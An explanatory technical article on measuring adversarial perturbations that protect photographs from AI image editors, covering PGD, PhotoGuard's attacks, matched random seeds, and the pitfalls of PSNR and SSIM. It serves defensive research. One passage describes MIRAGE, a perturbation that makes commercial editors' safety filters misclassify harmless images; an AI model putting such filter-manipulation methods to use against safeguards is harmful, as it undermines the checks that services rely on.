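# Measuring adversarial image quality and attack success with paired random seeds, SSIM, PSNR, LPIPS and CLIP alignment scores

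## Which images are compared, and what counts as success?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes an AI model malfunction. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues described image classifiers giving a different label to a picture that looked the same to a person. For about a decade, most researchers treated such perturbations as a security problem. Newer work uses them for protection. Someone who posts a photograph online may fear that a stranger will make a convincing fake from it with an image editor, a generative model that alters a picture according to a written prompt. A perturbation added before posting can make that edit fail. Researchers call the treated photograph "protected" or "immunized".

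Evaluating an adversarial perturbation requires measuring how little it changes the photograph and how much it changes the editor's output. The same scores are used for both. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels. SSIM (structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small regions. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images' features inside a neural network. CLIP-based scores use CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, to measure how closely two images, or an image and a prompt, agree. To interpret any of these scores, a reader needs to know which two things were compared and whether the experimenter wanted the score to be high or low.

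### The perturbation and its budget

Let x be the clean image, δ the perturbation and x' = x + δ the perturbed image. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change, which papers write as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 levels, and 16/255 by at most 16. The budget doesn't restrict how many pixels reach the limit or in what pattern, so two perturbations with the same budget can differ a good deal in how visible they are, and experimenters have to measure visibility separately.

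The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a quantity J that the experimenter wants to raise, such as the distance between two outputs. The gradient of J gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would increase J. PGD moves each value one fixed step η in that direction, cuts back whatever has gone past the budget (the "projection"), and repeats:

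δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∇J), −ε, ε)

A second clip keeps x + δ within the range of valid pixel values. To lower a quantity instead, the algorithm steps in the opposite direction. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent protection method, starts from δ = 0 and takes 20 steps of 1/255 under a budget of 8/255. A pixel value can reach this limit in eight steps, so it can still reverse direction in the remaining twelve.

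### How a diffusion editor makes a picture

PhotoGuard, a protection method, is the reference case for most later work. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues designed it in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) to target Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open latent diffusion model. Latent diffusion models operate mainly on a compressed version of the picture.

An encoder network E first compresses the photograph x into a latent z = E(x), a grid of numbers much smaller than the picture. The model then mixes random Gaussian noise into the latent over a series of steps, z_{t+1} = a_t·z_t + b_t·ε_t, where a_t and b_t set the proportions and ε_t is the noise (unrelated to the budget ε). Next, a network trained to predict the noise in a noisy latent removes it a little at a time. Each denoising step also uses an embedding of the prompt, so the latent drifts towards a picture that fits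 the words. Salman and colleagues used 100 denoising steps. Finally, a decoder D turns the denoised latent back into pixels.

The same model starts from pure noise when it makes a picture from a prompt alone, but it starts an edit from the noisy latent of the photograph, which carries the original composition into the result. A user can also supply a mask that freezes parts of the image, such as faces. The edit is y = G(x, c; s), where G is the editor, c the prompt and s the random seed that fixes the noise.

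Current editors still use an encoder, denoising and a decoder, but they feed the photograph in differently. According to *DiE-VL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit use a vision-language model to process the photograph and the instruction together and produce the signal that steers the denoising. Separately, an encoder converts the photograph into a latent, which is placed beside a second latent that begins as noise and becomes the output. A perturbation can interfere with either of these two routes from the photograph to the output. *DiE-VL* computes its perturbation from the vision-language model alone, without access to the part that generates the picture.

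### PhotoGuard's two attacks

The cheaper of PhotoGuard's methods, the encoder attack, works on the first stage only. It searches within the budget for the δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − z_targ‖²

where z_targ is the latent of some unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one. To a person x' still looks like the photograph. To the rest of the editor, which receives only the latent, it resembles a grey rectangle. The prompt still has its full effect, however. In the paper's own example, the photograph shows two men watching a tennis game, the mask protects only their heads from editing, and the prompt asks for "two men in a wedding". After the encoder attack the output still contains two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws that give the manipulation away.

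The diffusion attack pushes the final image towards a target x_targ, such as a grey image or random noise, by minimising ‖G(x + δ) − x_targ‖². It therefore accounts for the whole chain, including the prompt. In the wedding example, the suits disappear. The attack needs more computation because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. This exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so Salman and colleagues passed the gradient through only a few steps. They gave both attacks a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ran 200 steps of size 2/255. When Gu and colleagues later timed the two attacks on a newer editor, Stable Diffusion 3, the encoder attack took 8.4 seconds per image and the diffusion attack took 311.

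Both attacks optimise towards a fixed target and do not use the picture the editor would have made from the clean photograph. Salman and colleagues nevertheless scored the results against that picture. Gu and colleagues instead aim to make the edit of x' differ as much as possible from the edit of x, and their optimisation uses a clean edit as its reference. When a table ranks the two kinds of method together, the one whose objective resembles the score has an advantage.

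### Who the attacker is

The vocabulary comes from security research, where the attacker perturbs the image and the model's owner defends. Here, the person who perturbs the image is protecting it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such methods, call the owner of the photograph the "protector" and whoever runs the unwanted edit the "adversary". Salman and colleagues call those who make the perturbations "attackers", and under their policy proposal these would be the companies that build the editors. A high "attack success rate" in this literature is therefore good for the person in the photograph.

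The order of moves also changes, because the protector has to commit to x' before publication and cannot revise it afterwards. The adversary can then pick the editor, the prompt and the seed, and may crop or compress the file before editing it. A security researcher testing a defence learns most from an attacker with full access to the model, since that is the worst case, but for a protector full access is the easy case. Zhang and colleagues point out that the demanding test for a protector is an editor whose inner workings they have never seen, because that is what members of the public face.

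### The comparisons and their directions

An experiment involves four images: the photograph x, its perturbed version x', the clean edit y = G(x, c; s) and the perturbed edit y' = G(x', c; s). Both edits use the same prompt and seed, and therefore the same noise. The clean edit normally exists only in the laboratory, because an adversary who finds x' online doesn't have x and so never sees y.

Comparing x with x' tests whether the perturbation is hard to see, and comparing y with y' tests whether it changed the editor's output. Comparing y' with x shows how much of the photograph survived the edit, while comparing y' with the prompt c shows whether the adversary got what they asked for. This last comparison needs y compared with c as a baseline, because editors sometimes fail to follow a prompt even when the image is unperturbed. The arrows in the table show the direction a protector wants.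 "Image alignment" is the CLIP similarity of two images, and "text alignment" is that of an image and a prompt.

| Comparison | Question | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Image alignment | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x with x' | Is the perturbation hard to see? | ↑ | ↑ | ↓ | ↑ | – |
| y with y' | Did the edit change? | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ | ↓ | – |
| y' with x | How much of the photograph is left? | depends on the aim | depends on the aim | depends on the aim | depends on the aim | – |
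| y' with c | Does the output fit the prompt? | – | – | – | – | ↓ |

Every arrow flips between the top two rows. LPIPS measures distance and the other scores measure similarity, so its arrow points the opposite way from theirs in each row. On Stable Diffusion 3, Gu and colleagues' method reached a PSNR of 35.44 decibels between the photograph and the perturbed photograph, and 11.20 between the two edits. SSIM was 0.895 for the inputs and 0.345 for the outputs, and LPIPS was 0.119 and 0.673. Both sets of scores are good results, because the perturbation should change the photograph little and the edit a lot. A reader who took the 35.44 decibels for a comparison of edits would conclude that the protection had hardly worked.

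Printed arrows don't reliably show which scores count as success, because papers use them in two senses. In the table where Salman and colleagues compare edits, SSIM and PSNR have upward arrows even though the researchers wanted low values. According to a note under the table, the arrows mark greater similarity. Gu and colleagues use arrows to mark the better result, so theirs point down for the same comparison.

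### When has an edit failed?

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the classifier outputs a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested one such attack on ten classifiers and reported that they mislabeled an average of 60.88 percent of the attacked images, against 6.83 percent of the untouched ones. It also computed SSIM, PSNR, LPIPS and CLIP image similarity, but only between x and x', to check that the altered image still resembled the original. Work on classifiers therefore always treats greater similarity as better. Applying the same rule to image editors would misread half of the results, because editors produce a second pair of images to compare.

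Zhang and colleagues state the protector's goal in general terms as preventing the unwanted system from producing the output it was built to obtain. If the output is a label, any different label counts as success. But two edited images will nearly always differ in some pixels, so a difference alone is almost no evidence of success. Researchers therefore need another criterion for images, and the ones they have chosen contradict each other.

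The papers disagree most sharply about whether y' should be close to x. In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) try to make the editor return a somewhat degraded copy of the input photograph. Their perturbation concentrates the attention of the editor's early layers on the input image, which leaves less for the prompt. The closer y' is to x, the better the protection has worked. This method cut the share of successful edits from 81.4 percent on unprotected photographs to 24.0 percent. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead want y' to be far from x. Their perturbation makes the editor process a photograph of a dog, for example, as though it showed the footballer Ronaldo, so the edit loses the dog. PhotoGuard's grey target is also meant to move y' away from x. A low SSIM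 between y' and x would therefore count as success for Lee and colleagues but be a warning sign for Abdel Magid and colleagues.

Copying also distorts the comparison of the two edits. Suppose the prompt asks only for a tie of a different colour. The clean edit y then matches the photograph everywhere except at the tie. If the protection works perfectly and the editor returns the photograph unchanged, y' also matches y everywhere except at the tie, so PSNR and SSIM will be high. This counts as a poor result under the second row of the table, even though the adversary didn't get the requested edit.

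The right definition of success depends on the harm the owner wants to prevent, and Abdel Magid and colleagues say that protecting an image "is not a single objective". They criticise an earlier defence, DeContext, which weakens the photograph's influence on the output, because the editor can still build the requested scene from the prompt. That might be acceptable to someone who only fears being recognised in a fake, provided the person in the scene is a stranger, but the original person often remains recognisable. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that requested edits could still succeed on the original subject in full-length photographs, where the face covers a small part of the picture.

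Other researchers accept more than one kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues consider a protection effective if it blocks the requested change or corrupts the generated content. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, likewise count an edit as defeated when it misses the prompt or is too damaged to use, and they use AI models to judge each case. These definitions reflect what an adversary cares about better than a distance between y and y' does, but they rely on judgement rather than a formula.

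Attacks on commercial editors may leave no edited image to compare. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that existing protections, including PhotoGuard, did little against the editing services of OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their own perturbation targets the safety filter that checks an uploaded image before editing. The filter misclassifies a harmless photograph as forbidden content, and the service refuses the request whatever the prompt. They report success rates above 88 percent on all three services. A refused request yields no y' to score with PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS or CLIP, so the experimenter counts refusals instead, as one counts misclassifications in an attack on a classifier.

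## Why give the clean and perturbed images the same random seed?

A diffusion editor normally returns two different pictures when asked twice for the same change to the same photograph, because each run starts from new random noise. If an experimenter edits the clean and perturbed images with different noise, the difference between the results therefore combines the effects of the perturbation and the noise. Giving both edits the same seed removes the difference in noise.

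Unmatched seeds bias any score that measures the distance between the two edits, such as PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, and testing more images does not remove the bias. If the score is computed on each edit separately, as text alignment is, unmatched seeds only make the average difference less precise.

### What the seed controls

A random number generator is an algorithm that turns a starting integer, called the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence. A diffusion editor can take numbers from this sequence at three points.

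Every diffusion editor needs starting noise, whether it mixes the noise into the photograph's latent or keeps it in a separate one.

Some editors add more noise during the denoising steps. This depends on the sampler (also called the scheduler), the rule that takes the latent from one step to the next. InstructPix2Pix, the other editor on which Gu and colleagues tested their protection, uses a sampler called Euler-Ancestral, whose step is

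z_{j+1} = z_j + u_j · (σ_down − σ_j) + σ_up · ξ_j

Here σ_j is the current noise level and u_j is the network's estimate of the noise. The middle term removes more noise than the step requires, and the last term adds some back as fresh random noise ξ_j. The seed fixes every ξ_j. Stable Diffusion 3's usual sampler does not add this noise.

DDIM-type samplers have a setting called eta that controls the added noise. According to Hugging Face's *DDIM*, a documentation page for the Diffusers software library, a value of 0 corresponds to DDIM, which adds no noise after the start, and 1 corresponds to DDPM, an older method that adds noise as it goes. Salman and colleagues used 100 steps with eta set to 1 in the PhotoGuard experiments, so the seed may have controlled about a hundred further rounds of noise. But other schedulers in the library ignore eta, and the PhotoGuard list of settings doesn't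 name the scheduler, so the seed may have controlled no further noise.

The encoder can be random as well. The usual encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the latent, and the software may then draw the latent at random as z = mean + spread · ξ. Code in Hugging Face's Diffusers library draws the noise ξ from the same generator as the rest of the noise. Papers generally write z = E(x), which omits this randomness.

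In the expression G(x, c; s), s stands for all of these draws. Sharing s gives both edits the same ξ at every point. The latents still differ because x and x' have different encodings and the network responds differently to each. The experimenter wants to measure this difference.

### Unmatched seeds bias a distance

Squared error, the quantity behind PSNR, allows an exact calculation. Let m(x) be the average of all the edits that the editor could make of x with the given prompt, taken over seeds. Let V(x) be the variance of those edits around m(x), averaged over pixels. Define m(x') and V(x') in the same way for the perturbed image, and let D be the mean squared difference between m(x) and m(x'). With independent seeds, the expected mean squared error (MSE) between a clean edit and a perturbed edit is

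E[MSE] = D + V(x) + V(x')

With one shared seed it is

E[MSE] = D + V(x) + V(x') − 2C(x, x')

where C(x, x') is the covariance, across seeds, between the same pixel in the two edits, again averaged over pixels.

A null attack leaves the photograph unchanged, so x' = x, D is zero and C equals V. The shared-seed formula correctly gives zero. The independent-seed formula gives 2V(x), so the editor's own random spread is counted as an effect of the attack.

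Suppose two clean edits made with different seeds differ by a mean squared error (MSE) of 2,000. On the scale from 0 to 255, PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE), so an attack that does nothing would score 15.1 decibels. Lower is better for the protector, and this score would be respectable among published results. In PhotoGuard's own comparison of edits, the encoder attack scored 14.91 decibels and the diffusion attack 13.58. In Gu and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 3, at least six established protections scored above 15.1, so a method that did nothing would have beaten them if it alone had been scored with unmatched seeds.

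Unmatched seeds also hide the differences between attacks that do work. In the table, V is still 1,000 and the perturbation is assumed to shift every edit by the same pattern, so C still equals V.

| True shift D | MSE, different seeds | PSNR, different seeds | MSE, same seed | PSNR, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 15.1 dB | 0 | infinite |
| 500 | 2,500 | 14.2 dB | 500 | 21.1 dB |
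| 1,000 | 3,000 | 13.4 dB | 1,000 | 18.1 dB |

Doubling the shift from 500 to 1,000 lowers PSNR by 3 decibels with matched seeds, but by only 0.8 with different seeds. Testing more images with different seeds won't fix this, because every new pair also includes the editor's random variation between seeds.

SSIM and LPIPS don't split into terms as neatly, but the argument about the null attack still holds. When the inputs are identical, a shared seed makes the two edits identical too, giving an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0. With different seeds, SSIM stays below 1 and LPIPS above 0 even for identical inputs.

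Real perturbations also change how the editor responds to the seed's noise, so they don't shift every edit by the same pattern. This lowers C and raises the distance. In Gu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3, even non-adversarial random noise lowered the PSNR between matched edits to 20.78 decibels. In the extreme case, C falls to zero and the PSNR returns to 15.1 decibels, although the editor still makes pictures as good as before. The perturbation then acts like a change of seed, replacing one acceptable edit with another.

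### Matched seeds also save runs

Text alignment needs only one edit at a time. Let A be the score of a clean edit and B the score of a perturbed edit. The expected value of A − B is the same whether or not the seeds match, so there is no bias to remove. The variance does change:

Var(A − B) = Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)

Independent seeds make the covariance zero. If A and B have the same variance v and matched seeds give them a correlation ρ, the variance of the difference drops from 2v to 2v(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.4v, a fifth of the variance with independent seeds. Since averaging over n seeds divides the variance by n, 20 matched pairs are as precise as 100 unmatched ones. If text alignment varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, either design would estimate the attack's effect with a standard error of about 0.004.

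In simulation research, this technique is called common random numbers. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, called it probably the most widely used way to make simulation comparisons more efficient. One of their examples compares two single-server queues. If both simulations use the same random numbers for arrival and service times, an unusually busy run is busy for both queues, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference between them. Glasserman and Yao point out that the systems under study determine the two individual variances, so the experimenter can change only the covariance term in the variance of the difference.

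Sharing random numbers can also increase the variance of the difference between two systems. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found this in an inventory model, where shared random numbers made the results of two policies negatively correlated. Glasserman and Yao guarantee an improvement for systems that respond monotonically, meaning that a larger random number pushes the results of both systems in the same direction. This guarantee doesn't extend to image editors, because there is no reason for a larger value somewhere in the noise to always raise or always lower text alignment.

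Another of their results applies better to editors. As two systems become more alike and their outputs for the same random numbers converge, the variance of the difference shrinks to zero. A perturbation that barely affects the editor should therefore produce highly correlated scores, and pairing helps most where the effect is small and hard to detect. An attack that turns every output grey would destroy most of the correlation, but its effect would be obvious after a few runs. An experimenter can check the correlation from the paired scores.

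Glasserman and Yao also discuss synchronisation, which means using each random number for the same purpose in both systems. If the number that sets an arrival time in one queue sets a service time in the other, much of the benefit can disappear. For an image editor, the clean and perturbed edits must start from the same noise values in the same positions.

Medical modellers use common random numbers to compare individual cases as well as averages. *Keeping the noise down*, a paper on disease simulation, explains that synchronised random numbers allow comparisons resembling counterfactuals, in which a modeller follows the same simulated patient with and without a treatment. Pairing seeds allows the same kind of comparison between edits of the clean and perturbed images, so the distance between y and y' can be meaningful for a single photograph.

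### The rule in practice

In PhotoGuard's appendix, Salman and colleagues explain that they used the same seed for the original and the immunized photograph so that unrealistic edits would be "due to immunization and not to random seed". Gu and colleagues (October 2026) match the instruction, seed and sampling configuration within each pair, and evaluate with seeds they did not use to compute the perturbation.

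Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) apply the rule to a different kind of protection in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*. They retrain the editor's encoder and decoder so that an image treated with an existing protection tool comes out as a high-contrast pattern. To score this, they edit the treated image and its clean counterpart with the same model, prompt, edit strength, guidance (how strongly the editor follows the prompt) and seed. Changing any of the first four could alter the output as easily as changing the seed.

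Kang and colleagues' results depend on measuring small distances. On 100 paintings, the average LPIPS between the paired edits was 0.225 with the original model and 0.751 with the retrained one. They then simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the retrained model to remove the protection. They count the protection as gone once LPIPS falls to 0.225 or below. With the simplest version of their protection, it fell to 0.118 after 20 passes through the attacker's training images. With unmatched seeds, the distance between two edits of the same clean image could easily exceed 0.225, and the experiment might never show that the protection had gone.

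Kang and colleagues acknowledge that all these values come from one sampling seed. Pairing removed the seed mismatch within each comparison, but the results may still depend on the noise that this seed produced.

### Choosing a seed because the clean edit looks good

For each photograph, Salman and colleagues "first search for a good random seed", meaning one that gives a realistic edit of the clean image, and then reuse it for the immunized image. They don't say how many seeds they tried.

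Choosing the seed that gives the best clean edit can make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a judge rates the realism of edits from 0 to 100, and clean edits average 60 with a standard deviation of 10 across seeds. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the best of ten seeds will average about 75.4, which is 15.4 points above the mean. Part of that score reflects a lucky match between the noise and this exact photograph. A harmless perturbation could leave the average and spread of the ratings unchanged but reduce the correlation between clean and perturbed ratings to 0.8. The perturbed edit from the chosen seed would then average 60 + 0.8 × 15.4, or about 72, so the perturbation would appear to reduce realism by 3 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the apparent drop would be almost 11 points.

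This is regression to the mean, and it arises because only the clean edit had to pass a quality test. Editing the clean image twice with the same seed won't reveal the problem, because the two edits are identical and the apparent loss is zero. The selection makes the attack look stronger when the score measures quality or fit to the prompt, but its effect on a distance between y and y', such as PSNR, has no predictable direction.

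PhotoGuard's procedure is still sensible because it tests whether the perturbation spoils a fake that would otherwise have worked. If the clean edit already fails for a given seed, there was no convincing fake to prevent, so the experimenter learns little about protection from it. Real adversaries also try several seeds and keep the best picture.

But a real adversary has only x' and would search for a good seed on that. For a fairer comparison, the experimenter can try the same pool of seeds on both images, pick the best clean edit and the best perturbed edit separately, and compare the two. In the example above, both would then average about 75, so the harmless perturbation would not appear effective. This comparison suits ratings of quality and text alignment. Distances between edits still need matched seeds. For those, the experimenter can use every seed in the pool or discard only the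 seeds whose clean edits fall below a standard set in advance. Discarding obvious failures selects much less strongly than keeping the single best of ten. Scoring random noise of the same budget on the same chosen seeds gives a rough estimate of the remaining selection bias.

### When the same seed gives different noise

The program has to create a new generator from the seed before each edit. The easiest mistake is to set the seed once and then edit both images. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide for users of Diffusers, explains that a generator changes state as it supplies numbers, so a second edit with the same generator continues the sequence and gets different noise. Code that computes the perturbation can cause the same problem if it draws random numbers after the program sets the seed and before the edit begins, because the clean run skips that code.

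When an editor processes a batch of images with one random generator, each image gets noise from a different part of the generator's sequence. A clean image and its perturbed version in the same batch therefore get different noise, even though the log records one seed. To prevent this, the experimenter can give the Diffusers code a list with one generator per image and start both generators in a pair from the same seed. Some samplers have been sensitive to batching for other reasons. According to *Seed breaking changes*, a list kept by the makers of AUTOMATIC1111's Stable Diffusion interface, two of its samplers used to produce different pictures in a batch than singly with the same settings. The fix in February 2023 also changed the pictures that those samplers made singly, so a seed recorded before the update could give a different picture after it.

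Image size matters because the editor sizes the noise to fit the image. If the perturbed image is narrower than the clean one, the random numbers from the shared seed fill a grid of a different shape, and most end up in different positions. To test whether a protection survives cropping, an experimenter should therefore crop both images in the same way before editing them.

The same seed can produce different random numbers on different hardware. *Reproducibility* (2026), in the documentation for PyTorch, on which Diffusers runs, states that identical seeds may give different results on a CPU and a GPU. Results can also differ between GPUs. In *A6000 produce wrong results*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user summed a block of random numbers generated from the same seed on two GPU models and got −4.96 on one and 116.35 on the other. The sums matched on the CPUs of three machines. A reply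 explained that PyTorch doesn't guarantee the same random numbers across GPU models.

The same seed can also produce noise that matches only in part. In another thread on the forum, *Randn output differs locally vs Google Colab instance with same seed*, the original poster found that the first 10,240 numbers matched on two machines and the rest did not. The latent of a 512-by-512 picture in Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 16,384 numbers, so more than a third of its starting noise would have differed. Hugging Face recommends always creating the noise on the CPU when reproducibility matters. Running both edits of a pair on the same machine is also a sensible precaution.

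Identical noise doesn't guarantee identical pictures. Computers round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. PyTorch has several methods for computing attention, the operation that relates different parts of a network's input, and they add numbers in different orders. PyTorch also has a feature that searches for the fastest convolution method, and it may select a different one from one run to the next on the same machine. Users can turn this feature off and request deterministic methods, which are usually slower. Precision settings can also change the pictures. Version 1.8.0 of the AUTOMATIC1111 interface stopped storing part of the noise schedule in a low-precision format, which slightly changed every picture it made.

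Putting the clean image through the whole pipeline twice, once in place of the perturbed image, is a simple test for all these faults. The two edits should be identical. If they aren't, the difference between them is the smallest effect the experiment can detect, and a PSNR near 15 decibels would suggest that the noise isn't matched at all.

Pairing images by seed works only within one editor. Runware, a commercial image service, warns that two different models given the same seed will produce completely different output. An experimenter testing a perturbation on five editors therefore needs a clean edit from each.

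### Editors that don't expose a seed

Runware lets its customers set a seed, but many commercial editors don't. The experimenter then can't remove the editor's spread from a distance and has to measure it instead. This means sending the clean photograph to the editor several times with the same prompt, doing the same with the perturbed photograph, and computing three averages:

- CC, the mean squared error between two edits of the clean photograph;
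- PP, the mean squared error between two edits of the perturbed photograph;
- CP, the mean squared error between an edit of the clean photograph and an edit of the perturbed one.

From the formulas above, CC has an expected value of 2V(x), PP of 2V(x') and CP of D + V(x) + V(x'). The shift in the average edit is therefore

D = CP − ½(CC + PP)

Comparing CP with CC alone can mislead. Suppose CC is 2,000 and the perturbation makes every edit collapse into the same picture, so that PP is zero. If D is 800, CP will be 1,800. The perturbed edits are then closer to the clean edits than the clean edits are to each other, which looks like a failed attack even though the attack has changed every output. Subtracting the average of CC and PP from CP gives the correct answer, 1,800 − 1,000 = 800. PP is also useful by itself, because the perturbation has made the editor more erratic if PP is far above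 CC and more uniform if it is far below.

An experimenter has to average the squared errors before converting to decibels. The subtraction has no exact meaning for SSIM and LPIPS, but the experimenter can still check whether images differ more between the clean and perturbed groups than within each group.

To judge whether a difference could be luck, the experimenter can shuffle the labels "clean" and "perturbed" and recompute D for every way of dividing the edits into two equal groups. With five edits of each photograph, there are 126 such divisions, so the chance that the true one would give the largest D by luck alone is below one percent. With three edits of each, there are only ten divisions, so that chance is at least ten percent, which is above the usual five-percent threshold.

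Scores such as text alignment need only the difference between the two group averages, but without pairing they need more runs, five times as many if the correlation would have been 0.8. Alternating clean and perturbed requests over the same period also helps, because a company may update its editor without notice. If all the clean edits came first, the update would look like an effect of the perturbation. The same precautions apply to refusals like those Nasery and colleagues provoked. A safety filter may reject a harmless photograph on one attempt and accept it on the next, so researchers should submit the clean photograph as often as the perturbed one and report the difference between the two refusal rates.

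## What do PSNR and SSIM capture and miss?

PSNR and SSIM are full-reference metrics, which means they compare an image with a specific reference image of the same size. PSNR depends only on the size of the pixel errors, while SSIM also depends on where they fall, because it weighs them against the brightness and contrast of their surroundings. Neither measures what the picture shows, so both are much better suited to comparing a photograph with its perturbed version, where nothing has moved, than to comparing two edits.

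### From squared error to decibels

For two images a and b with N pixel values each, the mean squared error (MSE) is

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (a_i − b_i)²

PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error and L is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in ordinary image files. Halving every pixel's error raises PSNR by about 6 decibels. For colour images, researchers typically compute the error in each channel and average the results, according to *Image Thresholding* (2026), a paper on evaluation metrics.

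The perturbation budget ε sets a lower limit on the PSNR between x and x'. At worst, every pixel value changes by ε and the MSE is ε². Uniform random noise between −ε and ε has an expected MSE of ε²/3, which gives a PSNR 4.8 decibels above the limit.

| Budget | Every value moves by the full budget | Uniform random noise within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 40.9 dB |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 34.8 dB |
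| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 28.8 dB |

These limits help readers check published scores. If a paper states a budget of 16/255 but reports a PSNR of 22 decibels between x and x', either the perturbation exceeded the budget or the calculation used the wrong scale. PSNR also shows how much of the budget a perturbation used. The 35.44 decibels that Gu and colleagues reported at 8/255 correspond to a root-mean-square change of 4.3 levels, about half the budget.

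PSNR averages the error over all pixels, so noise that covers only part of an image gets a higher PSNR than the same noise over the whole image. Someone looking at the affected part still sees the noise at full strength. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) reports that PhotoGuard at 16/255 had a PSNR of 28.2 decibels in a test that perturbed whole images and 35.4 in one that perturbed only faces. The two tests used different photographs, but averaging alone could explain the gap, because confining the same noise to a fifth of the pixels adds 7 decibels.

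### Averages, identical images and overflow

The average PSNR of a set of images depends on whether the decibel values or the squared errors are averaged. If one perturbed photograph has an MSE of 10 and another has 1,000, their PSNRs are 38.1 and 18.1 decibels, which average 28.1. Averaging the errors first gives an MSE of 505, or 21.1 decibels. Researchers use both methods. *AudioLift* (2026), a paper on animated head avatars, averages the decibel values of individual video frames, while *Quality assessment of the MPEG-4 scalable video CODEC* (2009) averages the squared error over a whole sequence before converting it. Averaging the decibel values never produces a lower PSNR than averaging the errors first, and it gives less weight to the worst image.

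When the experimenter compares edits, averaging PSNR in decibels gives extra weight to the protection's failures. If nineteen pairs of edits score 12 decibels and the twentieth pair is nearly identical at 60, the average is 14.4. If the twentieth pair is identical, its MSE is zero, so its PSNR and the average are both infinite. Some programs might cap the value or drop the pair. Dropping it is misleading because identical edits mean that the protection had no effect on that photograph's edit. Counting such pairs and reporting the median is better, as is averaging the errors before converting to decibels.

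Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and arithmetic in that format can overflow. Subtracting 12 from 10 gives 254 instead of −2, and squares above 255 also wrap round. If the differences between two images are large and varied, the faulty MSE comes out near 105 and the PSNR near 27.9 decibels, however unlike the images are. A perturbation that changed every pixel by its full budget of 16/255 would appear to have no error, because 16 squared is 256, which wraps to zero. *AudioLift* avoids this by converting to floating-point numbers before subtracting. If plainly different edits all score close to 28 decibels, the experimenter should check for this fault.

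### How SSIM works

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) designed SSIM to predict how people rate distorted pictures. They assumed that human vision is adapted to extract the structure of a scene, so a change that preserves the structure should lower the rating less than one that destroys it.

The algorithm slides a window of 11 by 11 pixels over both images, one pixel at a time. At each position it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each image inside the window, and the covariance σ_ab between the two images. Pixels near the centre count most, with weights that follow a bell curve. Three terms then compare the windows:

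- luminance: l = (2μ_a μ_b + C₁) / (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)
- contrast: c = (2σ_a σ_b + C₂) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)
- structure: s = (σ_ab + C₃) / (σ_a σ_b + C₃)

Each term equals 1 when the windows match. The structure term is essentially a correlation, so it is negative where light and dark are reversed. The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. For 8-bit images, C₁ = (0.01 · 255)² ≈ 6.5, C₂ = (0.03 · 255)² ≈ 58.5, and C₃ is half of C₂. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary". The algorithm multiplies the three terms and averages the product over all window positions.

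With these constants, the product can be rearranged into a form that shows how SSIM relates to squared error:

SSIM = [1 − (μ_a − μ_b)² / (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)] · [1 − V / (σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)]

V is the variance of the pixel errors inside the window, so the window's MSE is exactly (μ_a − μ_b)² + V. SSIM therefore splits the local squared error into two parts, dividing the squared brightness shift by the local brightness squared and V by the local variance.

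### The same noise on a flat and a textured patch

Take the uniform random noise from the table, with a budget of 16/255 and a variance of 85.3. Add it to a perfectly flat patch, such as clear sky. The mean stays the same, so the first bracket is 1. The flat patch has no variance and the noisy one has 85.3, so

SSIM = 1 − 85.3 / (0 + 85.3 + 58.5) = 0.41

Now add the same noise to a textured patch with a variance of 2,000, such as foliage. The noisy patch has a variance of 2,085.3, and

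SSIM = 1 − 85.3 / (2,000 + 2,085.3 + 58.5) = 0.98

PSNR is 28.8 decibels for both patches. SSIM agrees better with the eye on this example, because texture hides noise that would be obvious in a clear sky, an effect called contrast masking.

An SSIM score therefore depends on the photograph as well as on the perturbation. A picture that is half flat sky and half foliage would score about 0.69 with this noise. Papers that test on different photographs can report quite different SSIM values for equally strong noise, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

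SSIM also depends on the form of the noise. If a perturbation brightens a flat mid-grey patch by 9.2 levels everywhere instead of adding grain, the MSE is again 85.3 and PSNR is still 28.8 decibels, but SSIM is 0.998. This is because the error now falls in the first bracket of the SSIM formula, which divides it by a very large number.

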